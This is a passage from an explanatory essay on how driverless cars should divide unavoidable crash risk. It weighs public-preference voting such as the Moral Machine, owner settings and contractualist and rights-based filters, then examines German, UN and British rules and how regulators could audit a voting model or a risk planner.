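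Condorcet's reasoning therefore depends on whether people make different mistakes or the same one. Survey evidence suggests that they often make the same one. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to save women over men when they had to favor one group, but nearly all of a similar group chose equal treatment when that was an option. At least one of these majorities does not reflect what people want from cars, and asking more people the same question would not have corrected it. Prejudice can also be widely shared, and Savulescu and colleagues point out that views about the subordinate role of women were once almost universal. Condorcet's reasoning also requires a right answer, so an advocate cannot easily combine it with the claim that there is no moral truth.

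A better argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. Savulescu and colleagues note that in a liberal democracy, a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having helped shape it. They count public support as a reason for a policy, but one that other reasons can outweigh.

An example from the Moral Machine's researchers shows that a simple majority can serve this ideal badly. In this example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, and either of two driving programs would cut the total to 20 deaths. The table adds an invented population of nine million people who travel by car and one million who cycle.

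| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Risk to each passenger | Risk to each cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 8.9 in a million | 20 in a million |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 1.7 in a million | 5 in a million |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 0.1 in a million | 19 in a million |

If everyone votes for their own safety, Program B wins by 90% to 10%. Compared with Program A, it lowers each passenger's risk by about 1.6 in a million and raises each cyclist's by 14 in a million. Each cyclist has about nine times as much at stake as each passenger, but only one vote. Averaging people's weights instead of counting votes can also give a minority less than its share of the decisions.

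### Whether a preference is a reason

In *The Immoral Machine*, the philosopher John Harris (2019) argues that the whole approach confuses popularity with permission. He attacks a four-step line of reasoning: researchers find out what the public prefers, present the result to owners and manufacturers as the best solution, treat citizens' agreement as a moral licence, and conclude that they may program cars to spare or condemn people outside them. Harris rejects all four steps, but the move from agreement to licence matters most here. *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines* similarly describes the Moral Machine as a market survey of whether people will accept a dangerous technology.

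"You had fewer years left than the girl" is a reason that the woman of 80 could have disputed, or answered by saying that her remaining years matter as much to her as the girl's do to the girl. "Three-quarters of people preferred it" is only a fact about other people's attitudes. The number of people who share the preference does not affect whether the reason about remaining years is a good one.

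Hubert Etienne, another philosopher, objects to the way people formed the preferences. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) summarises his view that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". He argues that people faced with such questions reason and argue about them instead of voting. Etienne also holds that a car is not a moral agent, so the chain of responsibility breaks when it applies an ethical decision automatically. The University of Oxford's notice for one of his talks calls theories of computational social choice, the field behind the voting system, a great danger for democracies.

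Etienne overstates the contrast between voting and reasoning. Democracies regularly vote on matters of life and death, including speed limits, and voters need not give reasons. But legislators debate a speed limit in public, and voters can remove them if it turns out badly. Nobody is accountable in the same way for an average of 1.3 million visitors' clicks. Whoever installed a formula based on that average would still be responsible for it, but could blame the visitors, who could reply that they had only been playing an online game.

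The Moral Machine's researchers claim less than Harris attributes to them. Their original paper offered the three strongest preferences for discussion, even if policymakers ended up rejecting them. In 2020 Awad, Dsouza, Rahwan and others replied to their critics. They agreed that policy experts, not a referendum, should regulate ethical trade-offs. But they argued that experts who know what citizens want can use that knowledge to break a tie among themselves. If the experts decide against the public, they can prepare for resistance and explain their decision.

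On this view, an official could reject the preference for the girl but would owe the 75% an explanation. That is a reasonable use of a survey, but it fits less well with the voting system that the same three researchers helped design, in which averaged preferences determine the decision instead of informing it. If public opinion only informs officials, they also need some other standard for when to overrule it, which the reply does not provide.

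### When most people would rank lives

Discriminatory preferences are the usual example of preferences that officials should overrule. Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller trolley studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. They think a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should count for nothing in policy, however many people share it. Anyone who agrees accepts that majority support alone cannot justify a policy.

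People may be less prejudiced than the forced choices suggested. Hölzer notes that in Bigman and Gray's research, the share of people who preferred to save those of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once equal treatment was an option. He also reports that Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, has said the team included status to show the limits of using such experiments for policy. The drop is reassuring about the public, but if 79.7% had still preferred to save people of high status when offered equal treatment, a manufacturer committed to following the majority would have had to build cars that favour them.

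*Why the moral machine is a monster* (Jaques, 2019) argues that the website's categories could not measure anyone's worth in any case. Its "criminal" might be someone convicted of using marijuana, and its doctor might be an abuser. Jaques's main objection is that an algorithm is a policy, whereas the website's scenarios are about what one driver should do in one accident. A choice that seems acceptable in a single accident may create an unjust pattern when every car repeats it.

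She applies this to age by imagining a supermarket car park full of cars programmed to spare the young. Children dart about knowing they are safe, while older people are almost certain to be run over. The elderly would lose access to public space, although they have as much right to buy groceries as anyone else.

This is exaggerated as a prediction. Cars in a car park move slowly enough to brake, so they would rarely have to choose whom to hit. At the illustrative rate used earlier, the United States would have about 275 crash dilemmas a year. Even if every one required a choice between a child and an older person, the rule would kill fewer than five in every million of the roughly 60 million Americans aged 65 or over. Jaques's description would be closer to the truth if planners applied the same preference to ordinary risks, for instance by leaving less room for older pedestrians at every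 crossing. Older people would then be in slightly more danger every time they went out.

The pattern of deaths a rule produces is not enough to show that the rule is unfair, because an age-blind rule produces a pattern too. More children would die than under a rule that favored them, and children also have a right to use the street. Jaques therefore needs a further premise about which patterns are unfair. She suggests that once engineers and planners have done everything possible to prevent such accidents, leaving the rest to chance may be fairer than deciding by law whom to favor.

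Age also differs from gender and status because everyone who reaches 80 was once 10. A rule that favours the young could protect each person in childhood and withdraw that protection later, while a rule that favours men would never favour women. For people who grow up with such cars, this is a serious answer to the charge of discrimination. It does not help the woman of 80, who was a child decades before these cars existed. She might have been willing to die in the girl's place, as many grandparents would, but choosing to give up her claim to protection is different from having a majority vote to remove it.

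Jaques's test also counts against rules that don't mention personal features. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. If cars stopped protecting people who cross illegally, that would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. In both cases she would change the street, with guardrails, better-placed crossings and clearer sightlines, so that fewer cars faced the choice.

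### People who were not asked

Actual surveys fall well short of the perfect one imagined here. The Moral Machine's visitors were mostly young, male and college-educated, and Hölzer adds that too few people from African countries took part to form a distinct African cluster. Small children, who are among the most vulnerable people on the street, could not have taken part.

A fairer sample would probably not have saved the 80-year-old woman, since visitors of all ages tended to favour the young. She would then be objecting to the decision itself, not to being excluded from it. Exclusion is a larger problem for cyclists and others who rarely travel by car, because their interests conflict with those of the people most likely to buy or ride in one.

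### The owner's own setting

One way to avoid imposing the majority's ethics on everyone is to let each person choose. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a dial in the car with three settings. The altruistic setting always protects people outside the car, the egoistic setting always protects the passengers, and the impartial setting saves the larger number.

A continuous version of the dial gives the passenger's life a weight of x and the life of someone outside the car a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the path with the lower result. Suppose that swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. On the impartial setting, x is 0.5. Swerving scores 0.25 and going straight scores 0.35, so the car swerves. If the passenger turns the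 dial to 0.6, swerving scores 0.30 and going straight scores 0.28. The car now goes straight, and the pedestrian faces a higher chance of death than the passenger would have.

The case for the dial is mainly legal. The law may excuse a driver who saves their own life at another person's expense, under the "state of necessity" defence. A programmer probably could not use this defence, because the programmer is not in danger and makes the choice in advance. Contissa and colleagues suggest that a passenger who sets the dial might escape criminal punishment as a driver would, although they could still have to pay damages and would presumably pay more for insurance on the egoistic setting.

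This parallel is weak, because most legal systems that allow the defence require a present danger. A driver who swerves in terror faces one, but a passenger who selects "egoistic" on the driveway does not. Even if the law excused both, that would only spare them punishment, without showing that they had a right to shift the danger onto a stranger.

The dial would therefore be easier to defend if it turned in only one direction. A lone adult who chooses the altruistic setting is accepting a risk to themselves, which is normally theirs to accept. The egoistic setting puts the risk on a pedestrian who has no dial. (With a child in the back seat, even the altruistic setting makes a choice for somebody else.)

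The dial does not settle the case of the girl and the woman of 80. Because the passenger is in no danger, Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths whatever the setting, but one person dies either way. An owner could decide the case only with a dial for age, and Savulescu and colleagues expect that people with such controls would program their cars to save people like themselves, or their own families.

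### One setting for every car

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would leave almost everyone worse off by creating a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a bad result for all. In an invented example, a city has a million people who all ride in cars and walk about equally often. Each year it has 100 crash dilemmas, each between one passenger and three pedestrians. Impartial cars sacrifice the passenger, and selfish cars sacrifice the pedestrians. The table shows one resident's yearly risk of death.

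| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's car is impartial | 100 in a million | 400 in a million |
| Resident's car is selfish | Almost 0 | 300 in a million |

The resident is safer with a selfish car whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses one, they all face a risk of 300 in a million instead of 100. A compulsory impartial setting would prevent this, so Gogoll and Müller conclude that it is in people's own interest, even though their cars would sometimes sacrifice them.

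The argument depends on dilemmas in which pedestrians outnumber passengers, because if every dilemma were between one passenger and one pedestrian, total deaths would be the same under either setting. It also depends on people being both passengers and pedestrians. Someone who always rides and never walks has a risk of 100 in a million under the compulsory setting and almost none if every car is selfish, so they have no self-interested reason to agree. People may also be less selfish than the table implies. In a representative German survey that Krügel helped to conduct, participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

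*The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, discusses another weakness of rules imposed on everyone. People who dislike a machine's ethics can refuse to use it, so a rule that philosophers can justify may still fail in practice. But pedestrians cannot opt out of other people's cars, so a regulator who bargains with reluctant buyers will hear more from passengers than from pedestrians.

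Even a successful argument for one compulsory setting leaves open what that setting should be. Minimising deaths is the natural choice when the numbers differ, but it gives no reason to choose between the girl and the 80-year-old woman. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and defends cars with neither. Designers could avoid an ethics setting for crash dilemmas by having the car always brake in its lane, but they cannot avoid one for ordinary driving, where any distance the car keeps from a cyclist divides the risk in some way.

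### Choosing without knowing who you are

Contractualists ask which rule people would agree to under fair conditions. In the version Rawls made famous, people choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person they will turn out to be. This removes the problem of the resident who never walks, because nobody behind the veil knows whether they are that resident.

The method gives a clear answer when the choice is between different numbers of people. Suppose a car must kill either one passenger or five pedestrians. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have a five-in-six chance of surviving if the car saves the five, but a one-in-two chance if the choice is made by tossing a coin.

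Age is harder, because the answer depends on what people behind the veil want. Suppose the girl has 70 years left and the woman has nine. Someone with an equal chance of being either can expect 35 more years if the car spares the girl, about 20 if it tosses a coin and 4.5 if it spares the woman. A person who wants as many years as possible would choose to spare the girl, but a person who cares only about surviving would have no reason to prefer any of the three rules, because the chance of survival is 50% under each.

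A stricter contractualist rule gives priority to whoever would be worst off. Derek Leben, an American philosopher, proposed one for automated vehicles in 2017, in which the car compares people's chances of survival on each path and picks the path where the lowest chance is highest. Suppose the brakes partly work, so that the girl would have a 60% chance of surviving if hit, and the woman, who is frailer, would have a 40% chance. The rule protects the woman, although age is not one of its criteria and most of the public would protect the girl.

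The rule also ignores how many people share a danger. A car following it would expose five people to a 59% chance of death each rather than expose one person to a 60% chance, which raises expected deaths from 0.6 to about 3. If somebody is certain to die on every path, the lowest chance of survival is zero on all of them, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

Experiments give some idea of what people would choose behind the veil. Savulescu and colleagues describe a study, the "Intensive Care Lifeboat", in which participants decided which infants should receive scarce treatment. Only two of 109 wanted to toss a coin between saving one life and saving five. Participants favoured an infant expected to live much longer than another, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41. On that evidence, a contractualist might save a 10-year-old before an 80-year-old,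 but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

These choices are still hypothetical, and the woman of 80 never agreed to anything behind a veil of ignorance, so the rule can bind her only if the reasoning is fair to her. Contractualists consider this an advantage over voting, because she can examine the reasoning and object to it.

### Deliberation and the filter of rights

Deliberation gives the public a role without treating its first reactions as final. Savulescu and colleagues call their version Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice. It adapts Rawls's idea that people should adjust their judgements and principles until they fit together. Awad, Levine and colleagues have since proposed a computational form of the same idea in *Computational ethics*.

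The organisers first screen survey data for bias, misunderstanding and unrepresentative samples. Where possible, citizens' juries then discuss the issues and identify the principles behind people's answers. Finally, policymakers compare the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. The more theories support a preference, the more weight it gets. If most reasonable theories reject it, policymakers discard it, no matter how popular it is.

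Savulescu and colleagues test several preferences this way, using three theories. Kantians hold that equal human dignity forbids trading one person against another, utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, and contractualists choose from behind the veil of ignorance.

| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Save women before men | No | No | No |
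| Save the young before the old | No | Yes | Probably, if the gap in age is large |
| Save people without a disability first | No | Depends how far disability reduces well-being | Possibly, for the most severe disabilities |

The preference for sparing women is not acceptable under any of the theories. The preference for sparing more people is acceptable under two, and Savulescu and colleagues are willing to set aside the Kantian objection because it conflicts so strongly with public opinion. The theories give different answers on age, and the team calls for further deliberation.

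Screening could change the result before policymakers consult any theory. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's data as fairly robust, partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same preferences. But both formats forced people to choose whom to save, and most participants in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted cars to ignore age when they had that option. The preference for saving more people may also depend on the forced choice. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that 81.6% of participants appear to have chosen equal treatment when they could, while 17.9% chose to save the larger group. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's 2025 book appears to reverse these figures, saying that 81.6% still wanted to save more lives.

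Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker for cases like age, where both the theories and the public are divided. Since most jurisdictions recognise a right against age discrimination, they conclude that the car should ignore age. This extra step settles a question the method would otherwise leave open, and settles it in the woman's favour, or at least so that her age does not count against her.

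Hölzer doubts that rights contribute a new moral argument. A Kantian already opposes discrimination because people have equal standing, and a human right against discrimination may express the same idea, so including both could count one consideration twice. Rights still add something, because governments agreed on them after long negotiation and before any particular accident. A manufacturer who cites them is therefore not choosing a theory to suit the case.

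Hölzer also points out that rights can exclude options without selecting one. The public can still choose among the options that remain. A ban on personal features removes only four of the Moral Machine's nine attributes. In the case of the girl and the woman, it leaves every impartial rule available, including staying on course and choosing at random. People could reasonably vote on which to use. The public could also help decide how much the number of people should matter, whether breaking a traffic rule should reduce someone's protection, and how to divide risk between passengers and people outside the car.

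The filter removes one of the main attractions of voting, which was that nobody had to choose between moral principles. Somebody now has to choose the theories and rights used to screen the public's answers, and Savulescu and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers might favour whichever theories or experts match their existing views. People still have a say in the risks they face, which is the more persuasive part of the case for voting, but only on questions where reasonable theories permit more than one answer.

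Those questions include the choice between Programs A and B. Both kill 20 people, both make cyclists safer than they are with conventional cars, and neither considers anyone's age or status, so a ban on discrimination would probably allow both. Nine million passengers could then still outvote a million cyclists. Dong and colleagues' combined veto rule would give the cyclists some protection, but if the other 90% of voters approved of a program, a group of 10% could block it only if all its members thought that about 89% of the alternatives were better. The organisers of a citizens' jury could give cyclists more seats than their numbers justify, because cyclists have more to lose, but they would have to decide how many.

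## What regulators require a manufacturer to show

In most countries, a manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before it can put driverless cars on the road. German law specifies what the car's software may take into account when the car cannot avoid endangering someone. The newer British and international rules require evidence that the whole system drives safely, and they appear to let the manufacturer make most decisions about who bears the remaining risk.

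### Germany's rules for unavoidable crashes

In 2016 the German government appointed an ethics commission on automated driving that included lawyers and philosophers. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), sets out ethical rules, and *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) traces which of them became law. Rule 7 gives human life "top priority", so a car should damage property or hit an animal rather than hit a person. Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", including age, gender and physical or mental constitution, in an unavoidable accident.

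The commission could not agree on whether the number of victims should matter. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One argument in the report relies on a Constitutional Court judgment about hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. Another argument is that when engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interests even of the people it later sacrifices. The commission did not reconcile these arguments. It refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, but suggested that minimising harm might be permissible when several lives are already in imminent danger.

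In Rule 8, the commission states that nobody can program a choice between two lives so that it is "ethically unquestionable". It reasoned that a human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but that a court looking back at the circumstances may not find the driver culpable. A programmer, however, has to write the instruction before those circumstances exist.

In 2021 Germany turned some of these rules into law. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909) requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system must choose which protected interest to harm, it must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, it must not weight the lives at risk by personal characteristics.

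Kirchmair translates the last clause as "harm to human life", but the German word is *Gefährdung*, which means endangerment. The ban therefore seems to cover choices between risks as well as between certain deaths. But it applies only when the danger is unavoidable, so it would not cover a car that overtakes a cyclist when it could have waited.

The Act omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims and does not require a car to save the larger group, so it leaves that decision to manufacturers. A manufacturer whose cars count potential victims therefore complies with the wording of section 1e. It might still face a constitutional challenge, because most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee of human dignity forbids trading lives against each other. Kirchmair argues against applying that view outside Germany. He contends that the right to life in the European Convention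 on Human Rights does not prohibit minimising deaths, and that legislators should settle the question because companies have no right to make such decisions.

A 2022 ordinance, as Kirchmair quotes it, says that a car may not subordinate the protection of other people to that of its occupants. This rules out the policy a Mercedes representative had described, under which the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first in a crash. The ordinance does not require the car to put other people first.

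A German manufacturer must make a legally binding declaration that its vehicle meets every requirement of section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. It must also assess the vehicle's risks and show the Federal Motor Transport Authority how it did so. The Act does not explain how a company should prove that its software ignores age. The European Commission's expert group also issued 20 recommendations in 2020, but they are only advice.

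The Act also limits when a car may break a traffic rule to serve another goal. If a car can continue its journey only by breaking a rule, it must stop in the safest place possible and switch on its hazard lights. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. The rulebooks that Censi and colleagues describe would let a car cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, but in Germany a car stuck behind a parked lorry would need the supervisor's permission first.

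### The United Nations framework

The UN vehicle forum adopted two versions of its rules on 24 June 2026 because its members belong to two treaties. Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, each bring the rules into their own law.

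Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave members six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

The framework has four main parts. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is its own set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards, and auditors check it. It must test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Once the cars are in service, it must monitor them and report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* calls "critical and significant occurrences".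 The cars also need a recorder for safety-related data.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on these documents and reports than on strict pass/fail tests. A crash test can have a pass mark because every car hits the same barrier, but no fixed set of tests could cover all the situations a driverless car will meet. A company could also tune its software to any tests it knew in advance.

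*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft. A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car overtakes cyclists at least as safely as a good human driver. It could argue that the car overtakes only when it can leave a certain gap, and that it recognises cyclists early enough to do so. The evidence might include simulated overtakes, track tests with a dummy cyclist and measurements of the gaps its cars have left on real roads.

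An assessor can challenge any part of that chain. If the simulated cyclists always ride in a straight line, the simulation provides little evidence of how the car would handle a cyclist who swerves round a pothole. Sidley notes that manufacturers have to show that their simulation tools are credible, and that authorities may ask for audits, demonstrations or more tests. An assessor could make the same criticism of the simulations of Geisslinger's planner, in which other road users never reacted to the car.

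### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules require a car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but they don't define that driver. In May, the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers should explain how they apply this standard. The proposal allows at least two methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A company can compare its car with a model of a reference driver or check it against a list of good driving behaviours.

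A reference driver gives a precise test, but how demanding it is depends on the reaction time assumed. Some respondents to a government call for evidence said British courts treat 1.6 seconds as a reasonable time for a human driver to notice a hazard and react. Suppose a child steps out 20 metres in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. A driver who takes 1.6 seconds to react covers nearly 18 metres before braking and, with braking at 0.8 g, hits the child at about 34 km/h. An automated car that did the same would match this reference driver, although a car that reacted in half a second would, with the same braking, stop after about 13 metres.

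The Dutch vehicle authority sets a higher standard in its work on automated lane keeping, where it defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Neither definition covers whom a car should endanger if it cannot stop, and someone could pass an examiner's test without ever having to make that choice.

Published outlines of the UN rules do not mention ethical choices. The American road safety agency's *Notice and Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2026) describes the draft rules under six headings: the driving task, the user, the manufacturer, testing, the safety case and monitoring. None concerns how a car should divide risk between people. This is only weak evidence about the full text, because an outline can leave out clauses.

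The safety case, which has to show that the car is free from "unreasonable risk", could still address how risk is divided among road users. In the earlier example of a fleet driving between lorries and cyclists, moving the cars closer to the cyclists cut total deaths from ten to nine a year but raised cyclists' deaths from four to six. A safety case that reported only the total would show an improvement. An assessor who asked for the figures for each group would see the rise in cyclists' deaths, but a regulator would need to say whether the extra risk to them was unreasonable.

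The FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the framework but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the framework does not definitively validate the technology. The FIA wants the rules to change as evidence from real roads accumulates. Officials are still working out how to apply them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the guidance document was under revision in September and that a new workshop on applying the rules first met in October.

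### The United States and China

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not automatically bind American manufacturers. According to NHTSA, each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of a new regulation into national law, and a member that decides it cannot must give the UN forum written reasons. In January, NHTSA asked for relevant data and for comments on whether the draft was technically sound, conflicted with American standards or would affect innovation, but it did not ask about ethical choices.

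American authorities can still restrict a fleet once it has driven badly, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. That power would be of little use against a planner that slightly raised cyclists' risk, because the effect might not show up in crash records for years.

China published a mandatory standard for automated driving systems on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The standard covers systems whether or not they need a person ready to take over. If a system does need one and that person fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a safer state. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a Chinese official explains that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

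### Great Britain's ten principles

A 2024 British law requires the transport secretary to consult a Statement of Safety Principles when deciding whether to authorise a driverless vehicle. Each year, the secretary must also compare the whole fleet's performance with the statement. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of the statement, published in June for a consultation that closed on 9 September.

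Eight of its ten principles describe good driving. A car should obey traffic law, stay under control, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. It should also cooperate with the emergency services, stay within its design limits and suit the place where it operates. The other two principles concern the safety of other people and bear most directly on how a car distributes risk.

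The draft sets the standard at careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Britain's law commissions had also considered the standard of a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. That standard would suit a company that ranks avoiding blame above reducing harm, as Censi and colleagues did in one of their tests. The Department for Transport rejected a stricter standard than "careful and competent" because nobody has defined one, and because going beyond the UN rules could delay cars that would make roads safer.

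It also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some time, British fleets will be too small to provide enough data. Even a fleet that killed nobody would have to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than the earlier American figure of 1.19 per 100 million miles. To show the same for cyclists' deaths alone, it would have to drive much further.

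Principle 6 says that cars should improve safety "for all" and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This addresses the distribution of risk more directly than anything in the outlines of the UN rules, but its effect depends on the baseline used to measure the increase. Suppose a company programs its cars to drive closer to cyclists, and cyclist deaths rise from four to six a year. The risk to cyclists is half again as high as it was before the change, but if human drivers would have killed eight cyclists on the same roads, the company can reply that its cars have reduced the risk.

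If human drivers are the baseline, the principle would also permit Program B from the previous section, which cut passengers' deaths from 80 to 1 but cyclists' deaths only from 20 to 19. No group is worse off, although passengers get almost all the benefit. The principle protects cyclists from becoming less safe but does not require that they share in the improvement.

The draft leaves out three principles that the government had considered. It treats the ability to drive without human monitoring as already implied, and says that cyber resilience and explainability, meaning the ability to give reasons for what the car did, are "best dealt with elsewhere". It points to a separate document on the wider regulations for cyber security, but does not say where explainability will be covered. The draft also has no principle for "transparent and risk-based decision taking", which some respondents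 had suggested as a behaviour to expect of automated vehicles.

A second document, also titled *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), summarises the 80 responses to the government's earlier call for evidence. Most respondents who said what a manufacturer should provide before deployment asked for a safety case and test results. Critics said the proposed approach relies too heavily on safety cases that manufacturers write themselves, and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. The respondents included eleven safety and road-user groups but no disability groups, although the draft names disabled people among those who need particular consideration.

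### Submitting a voting model for approval

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use the averaged weights from the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues in crash dilemmas, while a competitor uses Geisslinger's risk planner for all its driving. Regulators could ask each company for different material:

| | Voting model | Risk planner |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Survey questions, description of the sample, voting rule, all 23 weights | Formulas, crash data behind the harm estimates, weights, risk limit |
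| Tests | Predictions of answers it has not seen, checks that it switches on only in real dilemmas | Simulated harm to each group, comparison of predicted and actual movements |
| Logs | Features and score of every available outcome | Probability and harm for each person on every path |

The voting model would fail under German law because 20 of its 23 features count victims by character type, such as elderly people or doctors, and the Act excludes these characteristics. The manufacturer could remove the human types and refit the model using only the numbers of people and animals, whether the people are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally.

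The new model could still break the rule that human life comes first, because it adds up weights. Suppose a person's death lowers an outcome's score by 1.5 and a dog's death lowers it by 0.2. Killing eight dogs then scores −1.6, which is worse than killing one person, so the car would hit the person. Giving people a larger weight only raises the number of dogs needed to outweigh a person. To comply in every case, the car needs a rule that compares harm to people first and considers animals only in a tie, like the ranked rules in a rulebook.

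The weight given to passengers would depend on who answered the survey. The Moral Machine's visitors slightly favoured pedestrians, a preference the 2022 ordinance allows. If the manufacturer surveyed its own customers, they might favour passengers, and a model based on their answers would break the ordinance. New weights could therefore make a legal car illegal even if the formula stayed the same, and the manufacturer's safety management system would have to treat them as a change to the car's safety software.

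Legal crossing is harder to classify because it is a behavior, and the commission's examples of personal features are all traits. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the Act permits giving it weight, but the Act does not define "personal characteristics".

In a UN safety case, the manufacturer would have to show that adding the voting model does not make the car more dangerous. The averaged weights' 98.2% agreement with a simulated vote is not evidence of safety, and a special mode for dilemmas would be prone to false alarms.

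The British principle on local conditions creates a similar difficulty, because it calls for data from human drivers to come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The principle may not apply to survey answers, which are not driving data, but a regulator that insists on representative drivers could hardly accept moral weights from a self-selected group of mostly young men around the world.

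The voting model does have the advantage that an auditor can read its 23 weights and recalculate any decision by hand, which is impossible with a neural network such as the Ethical Decision Head. To test the network, an auditor could run pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in a pedestrian's apparent age and check whether the car's path changes. If it never changed in 3,000 pairs, the auditor could be 95% confident that age alters fewer than about one in 1,000 decisions in scenes of that kind. The pedestrians in each pair would need the same height and walking speed, or the auditor could not separate the effect of age from the effects of size and movement.

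### Submitting a risk planner for approval

Geisslinger's planner fits the German rules much better. It ignores age and gender, and it also satisfies the ordinance's rule on occupants when it weights everyone equally. The egoistic cost function from the first section would break that rule.

A regulator could not tell the selfish and ethical versions apart by watching a car in a few scenes. It would need to read the cost function or see results from many scenes.

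Reading the formula can reveal faults that tests miss. For example, the responsibility term printed in 2022 could reward the planner for endangering rule-breakers, which would conflict with the German requirement to reduce harm. The simulations did not test that term, but an auditor could have found the flaw with a few lines of algebra.

More accurate harm estimates could create a legal problem. Older people tend to suffer worse injuries than younger people in the same collision, so a model that used a pedestrian's age would predict harm better. The planner would then protect an older pedestrian more than a younger one at the same probability of a collision. The Act forbids weighting by personal characteristics whatever the motive, so leaving age out is safer, even if the manufacturer would use it only to measure harm and not to rank lives.

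Under the British draft, cars should be particularly considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. A manufacturer could try to meet this by doubling the weight on a child's risk. The car would then leave children more room in ordinary traffic, which section 1e does not prohibit. But the planner uses the same formula in an emergency, where a double weight for children would break the German ban. Making the car slow down near children before any conflict arises would be better, because it protects them without giving their lives more weight when the car has to endanger someone.

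The planner's risk limit is also not enough to show that a fleet is safe unless the manufacturer shows how rarely its cars come close to that limit. A limit of one in 100,000 gave the best results in Geisslinger's simulations. But if each car took a risk just below that limit once every mile, the fleet would seriously injure about 1,000 people per 100 million miles. On American roads, 1.19 people die over the same distance.

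### Recording why a car chose its path

In the street scene from the first section, an investigator could not tell from the car's movements alone whether a poor prediction or a moral weight had sent it towards the cyclist. With a record of the planner's calculations, the investigator could rerun the planner with a corrected probability or a different weight and see which change altered the path.

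Such a record would take up little space. Suppose the planner compares 100 paths ten times a second and stores a probability and a harm figure for each of ten road users on each path. Ten seconds of driving would produce 200,000 numbers, or less than one megabyte. An equally useful record would be harder to keep for an end-to-end network, which may never calculate a separate risk for each person.

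German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store data during accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. The list in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text includes position, speed, acceleration, weather and the software version. It does not specifically mention the paths the planner rejected or the risks it assigned to people. An investigator might be able to use the software version to find the right formula and weights, but the predictions the car made during the event could be lost.

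People with a legal claim after a crash can demand the stored data from the vehicle's keeper. An injured cyclist could therefore find out how fast the car was going and when it turned towards her, but the required data might not show why it did so.

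## Whether the public accepts and trusts these choices

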